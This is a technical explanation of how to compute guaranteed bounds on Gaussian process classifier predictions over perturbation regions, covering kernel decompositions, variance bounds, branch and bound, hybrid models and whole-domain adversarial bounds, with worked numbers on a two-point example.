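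The method starts by computing lower and upper bounds over T on the latent mean, m_L and m_U, and on the latent variance, v_L and v_U. Later steps convert these into bounds on the class probabilities and tighten them by splitting T. The bounds can be loose, but they must hold everywhere in T, so m_L may be below the true minimum of the mean but never above it. They apply to the Gaussian approximation that the GPC uses for its predictions, whether from Laplace or EP, and not to the exact posterior.

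### Why testing and exact optimisation fall short

Suppose a defender evaluates the two-point model at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and finds latent means of 0.58, 0.90 and 0.87. To rule out a negative mean between these inputs, the defender also needs a bound on how fast the mean can change. Each kernel value changes by at most 0.61 per unit of x, so the latent mean changes by at most 1.26 per unit. Since the test points are 0.5 apart, the mean between them is at least 0.42, and the model predicts class +1 on the whole interval from 0.5 to 1.5.

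Searching a grid is infeasible for images, because a grid over hundreds of pixels has far too many points. Gradient attacks need fewer evaluations, but they do not bound the score at points they do not visit. Blaas and colleagues found that GPFGS missed adversarial examples that their method located in the same region.

Minimising the class probability over T exactly is hard because the latent mean is a sum of n bumps, which can have many local minima, and the variance adds further curvature. Patanè and colleagues point out that no general method solves nonlinear optimisation problems of this kind. They instead solve simpler problems whose solutions give guaranteed bounds on the true answer.

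### An interval bound on the two-point model

The simplest safe bound takes the worst value of each kernel separately. Let T be the interval [1, 2]. As x moves from 1 to 2, k(x, 1) falls from 1 to 0.607 and k(x, −1) falls from 0.135 to 0.011. The training point at +1 has a positive weight, so it contributes least when its kernel value is smallest. The one at −1 has a negative weight, so it lowers the mean most when its kernel value is largest. Therefore

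m(x) ≥ 1.037 · (0.607 − 0.135) = 0.49

everywhere in T. The bound is positive, which already proves that the model predicts class +1 throughout [1, 2]. The same reasoning with the opposite extremes gives an upper bound of 1.03. The true range of the mean is 0.62 to 0.92.

The lower bound is loose because it combines k(x, 1) = 0.607, which occurs only at x = 2, with k(x, −1) = 0.135, which occurs only at x = 1. On the wider interval [0.2, 2.2], the two worst values are equal, so the bound drops to zero, although the true minimum is 0.25. With hundreds of training points, the calculation would use a separate worst-case input for each one, and the errors would add up.

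A better bound has to use the same x for every training point. Blaas and colleagues do this with a technique that Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* for a different, probabilistic guarantee.

### Separating distance from similarity

The technique writes the kernel as one function inside another, k(x, x′) = ψ(ρ(x, x′)). The inner function ρ measures how far apart the inputs are, and the outer function ψ converts that distance into a covariance. Patanè and colleagues define a bounded kernel decomposition on T as a triple (ρ, ψ, U) that meets three conditions:

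1. ρ is a sum of separate terms, one for each input coordinate, and each term is continuously differentiable.
2. ψ is continuously differentiable and has finitely many inflection points, where it changes between curving upwards and curving downwards.
3. U is a function that limits weighted sums of ρ. For any coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, the sum Σᵢ cᵢ ρ(x, xᵢ) is at most U(c₁, …, cₙ) at every x in T.

For an RBF kernel and inputs with p features, the first two parts are

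ρ(x, x′) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / 2ℓ²

ψ(ρ) = s² exp(−ρ)

where j runs over the features. The formulas also work with a separate lengthscale for each feature.

The remaining quantity is U, the maximum of Σᵢ cᵢ ρ(x, xᵢ) over T. The terms that involve feature j are all quadratic in xⱼ, so they add up to a single parabola in xⱼ, and the whole sum is the sum of p such parabolas. If T is a box, each feature can vary over its range independently of the others, so all the parabolas can reach their maxima at once. Each maximum is at one end of the feature's range or at the parabola's turning point, if this lies inside the range. Adding the p maxima gives U exactly, without a search in p dimensions.

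The latent mean does not split up in this way, because the exponential turns the sum over features into a product. The best value of one pixel therefore depends on the others. The decomposition separates out the part of the kernel that is easy to optimise and leaves a function of a single variable, ψ, to approximate.

Many other kernels have bounded decompositions. The rational quadratic kernel has the same ρ as the RBF kernel but a different ψ. For a periodic kernel, Patanè and colleagues maximise the term for each training point separately, so U can be larger than the true maximum, as in the interval bound. They also cover sums and products of kernels, and a family of spectral kernels that can approximate any kernel as closely as desired.

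If T is not a box, the defender covers it with boxes and takes the worst bound over all of them. Patanè and colleagues note that enough small boxes can make the error as small as desired, but in high dimensions this may take an enormous number. Using a single box can include points far outside T. For example, the smallest box containing an L2 ball of radius 0.5 around a 784-pixel image has corners at a distance of 14 from the image, so a bound over that box covers changes up to 28 times as large as the budget allows.

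### Two lines around each kernel value

For a fixed training input xᵢ, the distance ρ(x, xᵢ) stays between a smallest and a largest value as x moves through T, both given by U. The largest is U with a coefficient of 1 for xᵢ and 0 for the other training inputs. The smallest is minus U with a coefficient of −1 for xᵢ and 0 for the others. The method then bounds the curve ψ over this range with one straight line below it and one above.

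The curve exp(−ρ) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. A chord joining two points of a convex curve lies above the curve between them, and a tangent lies below it. The upper line is therefore the chord between the ends of the interval, and the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint. For the two-point model on [1, 2], the lines are:

| Training input | Range of ρ | Lower line (tangent) | Upper line (chord) |
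|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.974 − 0.779ρ | 1 − 0.787ρ |
| −1 | 2 to 4.5 | 0.165 − 0.039ρ | 0.235 − 0.050ρ |

The lines for +1 are at most 0.03 apart. Those for −1 cover a much longer stretch of the curve, and the lower one becomes slightly negative near ρ = 4.5, where the kernel value is 0.011. It is still a valid bound there, but zero would be tighter.

If ψ is concave on the interval, the chord becomes the lower line and the tangent the upper one. If ψ has an inflection point there, the method finds a line for each part and combines them into one line that is valid for both parts. This step is unnecessary for the RBF kernel, which has no inflection points as a function of ρ, even though its bell-shaped plot against x has two.

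The tangent formula in Patanè and colleagues' paper has the wrong intercept because it uses the height of the curve at the left end of the interval instead of at the midpoint. For the training input +1, the formula gives the line 1 − 0.779ρ, which touches the curve at ρ = 0 and lies above it everywhere else in the interval, so it is not a lower bound. Their verbal description, a tangent at the midpoint, is correct.

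The enclosure is tighter when T is small relative to the lengthscale. Suppose a training image is identical to x₀ and an attacker may change each of 784 pixels by up to 0.1. Then ρ runs from 0 to 3.92/ℓ². With a lengthscale of 8 and a prior variance of 1, this range is so short that the two lines are never more than 0.0005 apart. With a lengthscale of 1, the kernel value can fall from 1 to 0.02, and the lines are 0.58 apart at ρ = 0. Grosse, Smith and Backes used these two lengthscales for their GPCs on 1s and 9s and got similar accuracy, so models with similar accuracy on ordinary data can differ greatly in how easy they are to bound.

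### A bound on the latent mean

The latent mean is Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ). To bound it from below, the method replaces each kernel value with its lower line if the weight tᵢ is positive and with its upper line if tᵢ is negative. Let aᵢ + bᵢρ be the chosen line for training point i. Then at every x in T,

m(x) ≥ Σᵢ tᵢaᵢ + Σᵢ tᵢbᵢ ρ(x, xᵢ)

The first sum is a constant. The second is a weighted sum of distances, which U can bound. Since U limits how large such a sum can be and a lower bound requires its minimum, the method reverses the sign of every coefficient, finds the maximum, and reverses the sign of the result:

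m_L = Σᵢ tᵢaᵢ − U(−t₁b₁, …, −tₙbₙ)

The minus signs in front of U and inside it both matter. On [1, 2] in the two-point model, leaving them out would give a "lower bound" of 0.88, which is above the true minimum of 0.62.

With the correct signs, the line for +1 is the tangent 0.974 − 0.779ρ and the line for −1 is the chord 0.235 − 0.050ρ. Substituting the distances gives a single parabola in x:

m(x) ≥ 1.037 · [0.739 − 0.389(x − 1)² + 0.025(x + 1)²]

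This parabola opens downwards, so its minimum on [1, 2] is at one of the ends. Its value is 0.87 at x = 1 and 0.59 at x = 2, so m_L = 0.59, compared with the interval bound of 0.49.

The improvement is larger on [0.2, 2.2], where the interval bound was zero and could not determine the class. The linear enclosures give 0.248, which matches the true minimum to three decimal places. The bound improves because the two distances now have to come from the same x, even though the lines are no closer to the curves than before.

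To find m_U, the method applies the same procedure to −m(x) and reverses the sign. Patanè and colleagues prove that both bounds approach the true extremes as the box shrinks, provided that U also approaches the true extreme it bounds. An RBF kernel meets this condition because its U is exact.

### The upper bound on the variance

The latent variance is s² − kₓᵀ S kₓ, so it is largest in T where the quadratic term kₓᵀ S kₓ is smallest.

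As a function of x, the quadratic term is as irregular as the latent mean. As a function of the kernel values, it is a convex bowl with a single lowest level, because S is positive semidefinite (rᵀSr is never negative for any vector r). The method therefore treats the kernel values as variables in their own right, r₁, …, rₙ, and uses the linear enclosures to tie them to x. With lowerᵢ and upperᵢ for the two lines of training point i, the problem is

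minimise rᵀ S r

subject to: lowerᵢ(ρᵢ) ≤ rᵢ ≤ upperᵢ(ρᵢ) for every i

and: each ρᵢ is a sum of terms ρᵢⱼ, one for each feature

and: each ρᵢⱼ lies between two linear functions of xⱼ

and: x lies in T

The linear functions of xⱼ come from applying the same chord and tangent construction to the parabola (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²/2ℓ². Every constraint is now linear and the objective is convex, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves to its global minimum. Subtracting that minimum from s² gives v_U.

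The bound is safe because the true kernel values at any x in T satisfy all the constraints, so the program's minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum. The program's minimum may be lower, because the constraints also allow combinations of values that no input produces.

For the two-point model on [1, 2], the program gives an upper bound of 0.687, compared with a true maximum of 0.662. Treating each kernel value as an independent interval gives a slightly tighter bound of 0.666. The program's bound is looser because the tangent allows k(x, 1) to be as low as 0.584 at x = 2, although its true minimum on T is 0.607. Constraining each rᵢ to its own range takes almost no extra computation and lowers the program's bound to 0.663.

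### The lower bound on the variance

The smallest variance in T occurs where rᵀSr is largest, and this maximum is much harder to find. A convex function reaches its maximum over a region with flat sides at one of the corners. A search that moves from corner to corner can end at a local maximum, where every neighbouring corner has a lower value, even though the global maximum is elsewhere.

If each kernel value in the two-point model may lie anywhere in its own range, the region is a rectangle with only four corners to check. The largest value of rᵀSr is 0.921, at k(x, 1) = 1 and k(x, −1) = 0.011, so the variance is at least 0.079. With n training points, there would be 2ⁿ corners. This type of maximization problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

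Blaas and colleagues settle for a safe approximation, which they adapted from a method that Rosen and Pardalos published in 1986:

1. Compute the eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of S and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. In terms of the rotated variables zᵢ = uᵢᵀr, the objective rᵀSr becomes Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ², with no products of different variables.
2. Find the smallest and largest value that each zᵢ can take under the constraints. The objective and the constraints are both linear, so this takes two linear programs for each training point, 2n in total.
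3. Replace each term λᵢzᵢ² with its chord over that range. The chord lies above the parabola, so the replacement can only increase the sum.
4. Maximise the sum of the chords, which is linear, with one more linear program. Subtracting the result from s² gives v_L.

In the two-point model, the rotated variables are proportional to the sum and the difference of the two kernel values:

rᵀSr = 0.405(r₁ + r₂)² + 0.518(r₁ − r₂)²

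Blaas and colleagues also require each rᵢ to stay within its own range. With this constraint, the first four linear programs limit the sum to between 0.618 and 1.135 and the difference to between 0.582 and 0.937. The fifth gives a maximum of 0.925 for the sum of the chords, so the lower bound on the variance is 0.075. The true minimum is 0.091.

The table compares the bounds on [1, 2]. Its last column uses the individual ranges of the kernel values as well as the lines for both variance bounds.

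| Quantity | True value | Intervals only | Linear enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest latent mean | 0.617 | 0.488 | 0.594 |
| Largest latent mean | 0.924 | 1.025 | 0.950 |
| Smallest latent variance | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| Largest latent variance | 0.662 | 0.666 | 0.663 |

Intervals do better for the smallest variance only because the model has so few corners that checking all of them is possible.

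The error from replacing a parabola with its chord is at most λᵢw²/4, where w is the width of the range of zᵢ. Halving the range cuts this limit to a quarter, so the bound improves quickly as boxes shrink, but a large eigenvalue can still make it useless. In GP regression, the eigenvalues of S can be as large as 1/σ², which is 100 for a noise variance of 0.01. A range of width 0.2 could then add an error of up to 1, which equals the prior variance in the two-point model. A defender can replace any negative v_L with zero, but this gives no new information about the model because variance is never negative.

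### What one bounding step costs

The bounds on the mean are quick to compute. Blaas and colleagues state that the time is proportional to the number of training points, which treats the number of features as fixed. For the RBF kernel, Patanè and colleagues state that computing U takes time proportional to n + p. But the coefficients of each feature's parabola are sums over all the training points, so a direct calculation takes time proportional to n times p, about the same as evaluating the latent mean at one input.

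The variance bounds take far more computation. Blaas and colleagues count one convex quadratic program in n + p variables for the upper bound and 2n + 1 linear programs of the same size for the lower bound. For a GPC with 750 training images of 784 pixels, the lower bound on a single box takes 1,501 linear programs with 1,534 variables each. The eigenvectors of S don't depend on T, so the defender needs to compute them only once.

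The formulation by Patanè and colleagues has a separate variable ρᵢⱼ for every combination of training point and feature, or 588,000 in this example, but these variables are unnecessary for an RBF kernel. The chord of a parabola is parallel to its tangent at the midpoint, so each ρᵢ lies between two parallel linear functions of x. Substituting these functions into the constraints leaves only the n + p variables that Blaas and colleagues count.

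In a two-class GPC, the bounds on the latent mean are enough to prove that no input in T changes the class, because the sign of the mean determines the class. The variance matters for the range of the class probability and for decisions among three or more classes. It also matters to a defender who rejects uncertain inputs and wants to prove that this check would catch every adversarial example in T.

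Sparse models require much less computation. Patanè and colleagues note that the lines are needed only for the inducing points, so a model with 100 inducing points requires 201 linear programs instead of 1,501. A hybrid model needs an extra step, because T is a set of images but the GP receives features. The defender would first have to find a box that contains every feature vector the network can produce from T, and any looseness in that box would loosen the bounds on the mean and variance.

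## From latent bounds to a certificate for the class

A defender can turn bounds on the latent mean and variance over a region T into bounds on the class probability. Let Π(m, v) be the probability of class +1 when the latent mean is m and the latent variance is v. Every input in T has a mean between m_L and m_U and a variance between v_L and v_U. The smallest value of Π over this rectangle of means and variances is therefore a lower bound on the probability of class +1 throughout T.

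### The worst corner of the rectangle

With a probit link, Π(m, v) = Φ(m / √(1/λ² + v)), which always rises with m. The smallest value therefore uses m_L. A larger variance pulls the probability towards one half, which lowers it if m_L is positive and raises it if m_L is negative. Patanè and colleagues accordingly choose the variance by the sign of the mean:

| Bound on the probability | Mean | Variance if that mean is positive | Variance if that mean is negative |
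|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | m_L | v_U | v_L |
| Upper | m_U | v_L | v_U |

For the two-point model on [1, 2], the linear enclosures put the mean between 0.594 and 0.950 and the variance between 0.075 and 0.663. The probability of class +1 is therefore at least Φ(0.594/√1.663) = 0.677 and at most Φ(0.950/√1.075) = 0.820. The true range is 0.684 to 0.809. Exact bounds on the mean and variance would still give an upper bound of 0.812, because the formula combines the largest mean, at x = 1.20, with the smallest variance, at x = 1.

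Using the wrong variance can make the lower bound invalid. On [−0.5, 1.5], the smallest mean is −0.578 and the variance runs from 0.091 to 0.404. The rule pairs the negative mean with the smallest variance and gives a lower bound of 0.290. The largest variance would give 0.313, which is not a valid lower bound because the probability at x = −0.5 is 0.302.

The logistic link has no closed form for Π, but the same corners are the worst. Let g be the logistic function, g′ its slope, φ the standard normal density and s the latent standard deviation. Patanè and colleagues differentiate the class probability with respect to s and get

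∂Π/∂s = ∫₀^∞ t · [g′(m + st) − g′(m − st)] · φ(t) dt

The slope g′ is symmetric about zero and decreases away from it. If m is positive, m + st is further from zero than m − st, so the bracket is negative for every t and the probability falls as s grows. If m is negative, the probability rises as s grows. The defender therefore needs only one numerical integral for each bound.

Blaas and colleagues also give a bound that works for any continuous link that never decreases. They divide the latent values into intervals. On each interval, the link is at least its value at the left end. They multiply that value by the smallest probability, over all permitted means and variances, that the latent value falls in the interval, and add up the products. This bound is looser because the smallest probability can occur at a different mean and variance for each interval.

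### Labels and confidence with two classes

The sign of the latent mean decides the class with either the logistic or the probit link. Both links are symmetric (the link at −f equals one minus the link at f), so a latent mean of zero gives a probability of one half whatever the variance. For an input of class +1, m_L > 0 therefore certifies the label on its own.

When certifying only the label, the defender can therefore skip the quadratic and linear programs that bound the variance on each box, so label certificates take much less computation than confidence certificates.

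The variance matters again if the user acts only when the predicted probability exceeds some threshold. On [1, 2], the lower bound of 0.677 proves that a user with a threshold of 0.65 would accept every input as class +1. This cannot be certified for a threshold of 0.70, because the probability at x = 2 is 0.684. The variance also matters if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, since the best threshold is then no longer one half.

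### Several classes

With three or more classes, the class with the largest latent mean may not be the predicted class. Suppose a model gives the highest probability to the class most likely to have the largest latent value, as in the hybrid of Bradshaw and colleagues. Class A has mean 0.1 and variance 0, while classes B and C have mean 0, variance 1 and independent latent values. A's latent value exceeds B's with probability Φ(0.1) = 0.54, and exceeds both B's and C's with probability 0.54² = 0.29. B and C each have the largest value with probability 0.35. If their variances were also zero, A would be certain to have the largest value.

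A certificate for the label therefore has to compare probabilities. Patanè and colleagues check whether the predicted class's smallest probability over T exceeds every other class's largest. Passing this test rules out adversarial examples, but the test can fail even when none exist. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 at one input in T and 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 at another. The first class has the highest probability at both inputs, but its minimum of 0.45 is below the second class's maximum of 0.48. Blaas and colleagues give the exact condition in a footnote: the predicted class's probability minus the largest of the others must stay positive throughout T.

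To bound the probabilities for the softmax link, Patanè and colleagues cut the space of latent values, which has one dimension per class, into boxes. The softmax probability of a class rises with its own latent value and falls with the others. Within a box, it is therefore smallest at the corner where the class's own value is lowest and all the other values are highest. The lower bound is a sum over the boxes:

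π(x) ≥ Σ (softmax at the worst corner of the box) × (smallest probability in T that the latent values fall in the box)

For the second factor, they write the probability of a box as a chain of one-dimensional probabilities, each conditional on the latent values of the classes earlier in the chain. They then bound each conditional mean and variance with interval arithmetic. Their formula for the conditional mean has a minus sign where the standard formula has a plus, which would reverse the effect of any correlation between latent values.

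The number of latent boxes needed for an error of ε grows like (1/ε)^C, where C is the number of classes. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10⁶ boxes for three classes and 10²⁰ for ten.

### Branch and bound

A single bound over the whole of T is often too loose to decide anything. Branch and bound improves it by splitting T and bounding each part separately. Patanè and colleagues' algorithm finds the smallest class probability in T, to within a chosen error ε, as follows:

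1. Start a list of regions that contains only T.
2. Take the region R with the lowest lower bound off the list.
3. Bound the mean and variance over R, and convert them to a lower bound on the probability.
4. Evaluate the model at an input in R. The result is an upper bound on the minimum, which cannot exceed the probability at any particular input. The optimisations in step 3 yield four promising inputs, and the algorithm keeps the best of them.
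5. If the two bounds for R differ by more than ε, cut R in half along a randomly chosen feature and put both halves on the list. They start with R's bounds.
6. Update the bounds for T. The lower bound is the lowest over all regions, and the upper bound is the lowest probability found so far. Stop if they differ by at most ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

The published update takes the lowest bound among the regions still on the list. An implementation must also keep the bounds of regions removed in step 2 without being split, or its final lower bound could exceed the true minimum.

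The defender can discard, or prune, any region whose lower bound is above a probability already found elsewhere, because that region cannot contain the minimum. A defender who only wants a label certificate can also prune every region where m_L is positive, and can stop at the first input with a negative mean.

For example, in the two-point model, x₀ = 1.5 and a budget of 2 give T = [−0.5, 3.5]. PGD from x₀ moved right to 3.5 and missed the adversarial examples on the left. The table uses the simplest bound on the mean, which takes the worst value of each kernel separately.

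| Region | Lower bound on the mean | Mean at a tested input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 3.5] | −0.87 | 0.87 at x = 1.5 | Undecided, split at 1.5 |
| [−0.5, 1.5] | −0.58 | −0.58 at x = −0.5 | Adversarial example |
| [1.5, 3.5] | 0.00 | 0.05 at x = 3.5 | No input of class −1 |

The first bound combines the kernel value for the training point at +1, taken at x = 3.5, with the kernel value for the training point at −1, taken at x = −0.5. After the split, both worst values on the left half occur at x = −0.5, so the bound there is exact. The smallest mean in T is −0.58, and the search can stop. The linear enclosures would not have needed the split. They give a bound of −0.60 over all of T, and the lower-bounding parabola has its minimum at x = −0.5, so evaluating the model there immediately finds the adversarial example.

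With a budget of 1.4, T is [0.1, 2.9] and the same method produces a certificate. The first lower bound is −0.40, which is negative and so cannot certify class +1. Splitting T at 1.5 gives a lower bound of about 0.125 on each half, so the classifier assigns every input in T to class +1.

### Convergence and cost

Patanè and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any error ε > 0 after finitely many steps. The proof requires the bounds to be valid on every region and the gap between them to shrink to zero as regions get smaller, at a rate that does not depend on where the region lies. The gap shrinks this way if the bounds on the mean and variance approach the true extremes, as they do for an RBF kernel.

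For two classes, the argument uses latent intervals chosen so that the link rises by 1/M over each one. Replacing the link with its value at the left end of each interval changes the probability by at most 1/M. The remaining error comes from not knowing the mean and variance exactly, and it vanishes as the region shrinks. With M = 2/ε, each of these two errors is at most ε/2 once the region is small enough. The corner bounds for the probit and logistic links are tighter than the interval bound, so they also converge.

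The proof assumes that repeated splitting makes regions small in every direction. Choosing the feature at random does not strictly guarantee this, whereas always splitting the longest side does.

The method is also an anytime algorithm, so its bounds are valid even if the defender stops the search early. By then, the search may have found a certificate or an adversarial example, or the range between the bounds may still include one half, which leaves the question undecided. This last outcome is likely if the true minimum is very close to one half.

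In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker may change. Halving every feature once gives about a thousand regions for 10 features and a million for 20. A GPC with 750 training images needs 1,501 linear programs per region, so certifying confidence over a thousand regions would take about 1.5 million programs. An L0 budget of three pixels keeps each search three-dimensional, but the defender has to repeat it for every choice of three pixels.

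### Faster searches on the latent mean

For two classes, the only question is whether the latent mean falls below zero somewhere in T. Engineers face nearly the same problem when they use a GP in place of an expensive experiment and look for its minimum. *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization* (Tang, Kudva and colleagues, 2026) solves this minimization problem with much tighter bounds. It divides the kernel curve into six segments and bounds each one separately, whereas Patanè and colleagues use one pair of lines for each kernel value.

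The extra precision turns every bounding step into a mixed-integer problem, which takes longer to solve. The method therefore uses segments only for training points whose term in the mean can reach 0.01 in absolute value within the region. Every other point gets the simple interval bound and adds at most 0.01 of slack, but 500 such points could add up to 5, so the bound may still be loose on large regions.

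On a chemical reaction problem with 78 training points and four inputs, the method examined 110 regions and took 33.5 seconds on one processor core. SCIP, a general-purpose solver, examined 66,222 regions and took 107 seconds. On a 3D-printing problem with 100 training points and four inputs, the method took 18 minutes on 16 cores and did not finish within an hour on a single core. The largest training sets had 1,500 points, but only in two dimensions. The tests with six to ten dimensions used at most 600 points, and the method did not solve all of them within ten minutes.

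These were regression models, but the latent mean of a GPC has the same form. Certifying a label could be easier than finding the minimum, because it requires only the minimum's sign. The stopping rule would have to change, though, because Tang and colleagues accept an absolute gap of 0.1, which is too wide to determine the sign of a minimum close to zero. They leave the variance for future work because it involves a double sum over kernel values, so their method cannot yet certify confidence.

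Simplifying the model can also speed up the search. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Acquisition Functions Using a Piecewise-Linear Kernel Approximation*, approximate the kernel with straight segments and optimise the resulting function globally. Tang and colleagues point out that the answer is optimal for the simplified model but not necessarily for the original, so a certificate would need a margin for the difference. If no kernel value is off by more than e, the latent mean is off by at most e times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2.07e in the two-point model.

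### Certifying a hybrid model

For a hybrid, the defender applies the GP bounds to a box that contains every feature vector the network can produce from T. If the GP gives the same class everywhere in this box, the hybrid gives the same class for every image in T.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, combine network bounds and GP bounds in this way for regression. They enclose each network output between two linear functions of the input, use these to find the feature box, and apply Patanè and colleagues' bounds on the mean and variance. Their hybrids predict how a vehicle or other system moves, and the bounds help prove that a controller will reach its goal safely.

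For a three-dimensional model of a car, they divided the space of positions and orientations into about 20,000 regions. The table shows how many minutes each kind of bound took.

| Model | Network bounds | GP bounds |
|---|---|---|
| GP without a network | – | 4,866 |
| Hybrid, each GP receives all features | 419 | 64 |
| Hybrid, each GP receives one feature | 419 | 9 |

Adding a network made the whole calculation about ten times faster, because the GP was much easier to bound on the learned features. In a five-dimensional example, the network bounds took 260 minutes and the GP bounds took less than 6. The network was also the main source of looseness in the bounds.

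Looseness in the network bounds is harder to remove than looseness in the GP bounds. Suppose the two-point model is the GP layer and the images in T produce features between 0.5 and 1.5. The latent mean is at least 0.58 over that range, so the class cannot change. If the network bounds widen the feature box by 0.6 on each side, it runs from −0.1 to 2.1 and crosses the decision boundary. Splitting the feature box cannot help, because it contains points of the other class, even though no image in T produces them. The defender has to split the box of images or compute tighter network bounds. Reed and colleagues split the original regions and could reuse the existing linear bounds on each part, but they had at most five input dimensions to split.

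Their networks had two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. Bradshaw and colleagues' main MNIST hybrid has 784 pixels, 100 features and ten classes. Ten classes would make the latent boxes impractical, but a simpler sufficient condition is available for a link that favours the largest latent value. If the latent values are independent at each input, the probability that class c has the largest one is at least

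1 − Σ Φ( −(m_c − m_j) / √(v_c + v_j) )

where j runs over the other classes. Whenever this exceeds one half, the model predicts class c. If class c leads each of nine rivals by three standard deviations of the difference, its probability is at least 0.988. The defender can evaluate the condition from separate bounds on each class's mean and variance, without cutting up the latent space. The feature box would still have to be tight enough for these bounds to be useful.

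As of December 2026, no published work appears to certify a hybrid GP classifier against adversarial examples. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) calls robustness guarantees for GPs relatively underexplored and refers to the bounds of Blaas and colleagues for classification.

The closest recent work is again on control. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) compress a system's state with a specially constrained network and prove properties of the compressed system that also hold for the original. Their largest example has 26 dimensions. Because several states can share one compressed point, Reed et al. adapt the GP to predict a set of possible next points. An image classifier with feature collapse has a similar many-to-one mapping, but their method verifies how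 a system evolves and does not bound class probabilities.

Even a certificate for a hybrid would prove only that its prediction stays the same, not that the prediction is correct. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) instead bounds the distance between a GP's mean and the true function. If the noise is bounded, the error is at most a constant times the latent standard deviation, plus a term for the noise. The constant depends on an upper limit that the user has to supply for the true function's complexity, as measured by the kernel. Low variance then guarantees a small error if that limit is correct and small enough. The result does not apply directly to a GPC, because class labels are not measurements of the latent function with bounded noise added.

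## Guarantees over the whole input domain and over sampled functions

A certificate at a test point covers a single perturbation region T, so a defender has to compute a new one for every input. It also concerns the class probability, which averages over all the latent functions that remain plausible after training. Smith and colleagues instead derived a bound that holds for every input in the domain. Cardelli and colleagues considered a single test point but bounded how many of the individual latent functions are stable there.

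### What counts as a confident mistake

No useful classifier can resist small changes to every input, because a tiny change to an input beside the decision boundary can change its class. Smith and colleagues therefore count only attacks that turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other, which means moving the latent mean across a gap between two thresholds. Their adversarial bound is a lower bound on the number of features an attacker must change to cross that gap, where each changed feature may take any value in its permitted range.

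As in the two-point model, a fixed probability threshold can make a model look robust only because it is never confident. Stronger regularisation has this effect on logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, because it shrinks the weights. Smith and colleagues set the thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent mean over the training points, so that the gap shrinks along with the model. (They give the latent distance between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 as 2.94. It is actually 5.89, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.)

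With this choice, only 5% of the training points lie beyond each threshold and count as "confident", so the guarantee applies to inputs like those in the most extreme tenth of the data. The other inputs start closer to the boundary and may need fewer changes.

### The effect of changing one feature

The method first bounds how far a change to a single feature can raise the latent mean. An RBF kernel is a product of one factor per feature. Suppose feature j moves from u to w while the other features, written x†, stay fixed. The latent mean then changes by

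Σᵢ tᵢ [κ(w, xᵢⱼ) − κ(u, xᵢⱼ)] · k(x†, xᵢ†)

where κ is the kernel's factor for feature j and xᵢ† is training point i without that feature. The method replaces each tᵢ[…] by its largest possible value bᵢ, choosing the best u and w separately for each training point. What remains is a weighted sum of kernels, Σᵢ bᵢ k(x†, xᵢ†), and its peak over all x† bounds the effect of feature j from any starting input.

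The two-point model has only one feature, so nothing remains after removing it and the bound is b₁ + b₂. On a domain from −2 to 2, the training point at +1 contributes most on the path from −2 to 1, and the one at −1 contributes most on the path from −1 to 2. Each contributes 1.03, so the bound is 2.05. The true largest increase is 1.85, on the path from −1.20 to 1.20. The bound is too high because no path starts at both −2 and −1.

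This error can be severe when there are many training points. Smith and colleagues give the example of four kernels of height 1 in a row, with little overlap. Moving along the row can raise their sum by at most about 1, but the bound adds each kernel's separate increase and gives 4.

### Slices and the four path cases

To tighten the bound, the method cuts the domain into slices at right angles to feature j and bounds each route through the slices separately. A slice can play four parts in a route:

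| Part of the path inside the slice | Where it begins | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The start | Anywhere in the slice | On the upper edge |
| A middle stretch | On the lower edge | On the upper edge |
| The end | On the lower edge | Anywhere in the slice |
| The whole path | Anywhere in the slice | Anywhere in the slice |

For each training point, the method works out the largest increase in each case and adds up the increases along the path. It repeats this for every unbroken run of slices. Three slices give six runs, and 100 slices give 5,050. To cover paths in the opposite direction, it repeats the whole calculation with the signs of the weights reversed.

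In the row of four kernels, three slices reduce the bound from 4 to less than 1.5 for a path from the first slice to the last. In the two-point model, 16 slices of width 0.25 reduce the bound from 2.05 to 1.92.

The method must still find the peak of the weighted sum over the remaining features. With few dimensions, it evaluates the sum on a grid and allows for a higher peak between grid points. A sum of positive RBF kernels cannot fall from its peak faster than a single kernel centred there. If the grid has spacing h in q dimensions, the peak is therefore at most the largest grid value divided by exp(−h²q/8ℓ²). With a spacing of half a lengthscale, this correction adds 10% to the bound in three dimensions. In 474 dimensions, the grid would be too large to evaluate, and the correction would multiply the bound by 2.7 million.

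For images, Smith and colleagues first project the training points onto a few principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. A projection never lengthens a distance, so it never lowers a kernel value. The bound therefore stays valid as long as all the weights are positive. But slicing can produce negative weights, because a path that crosses a whole slice may lower a training point's contribution. The method pairs each negative kernel with the nearest positive one and replaces both with a single positive kernel that is at least as high as their sum everywhere.

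### From one feature to several

The bound for each feature holds from any starting input, so it still holds after the attacker has changed other features. The method sorts the bounds from largest to smallest and adds them until the total reaches the gap between the thresholds. The number of terms in the sum is the adversarial bound. (The journal version states this rule the wrong way round, as the first total *below* the gap, but its proof uses the correct one.)

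For a classifier of credit applications trained on 400 points, the gap was 2.13. With two slices, the most influential feature could raise the latent mean by up to 2.46, so the method could not rule out a confident mistake from changing one feature. Six slices lowered this bound to 2.08, which guaranteed that a confident mistake would require changing at least two features. A hundred slices lowered it to 1.88 but did not improve the guarantee, because two features together could still add up to 3.68. The calculation took 46 seconds with two slices and 335 seconds with 100.

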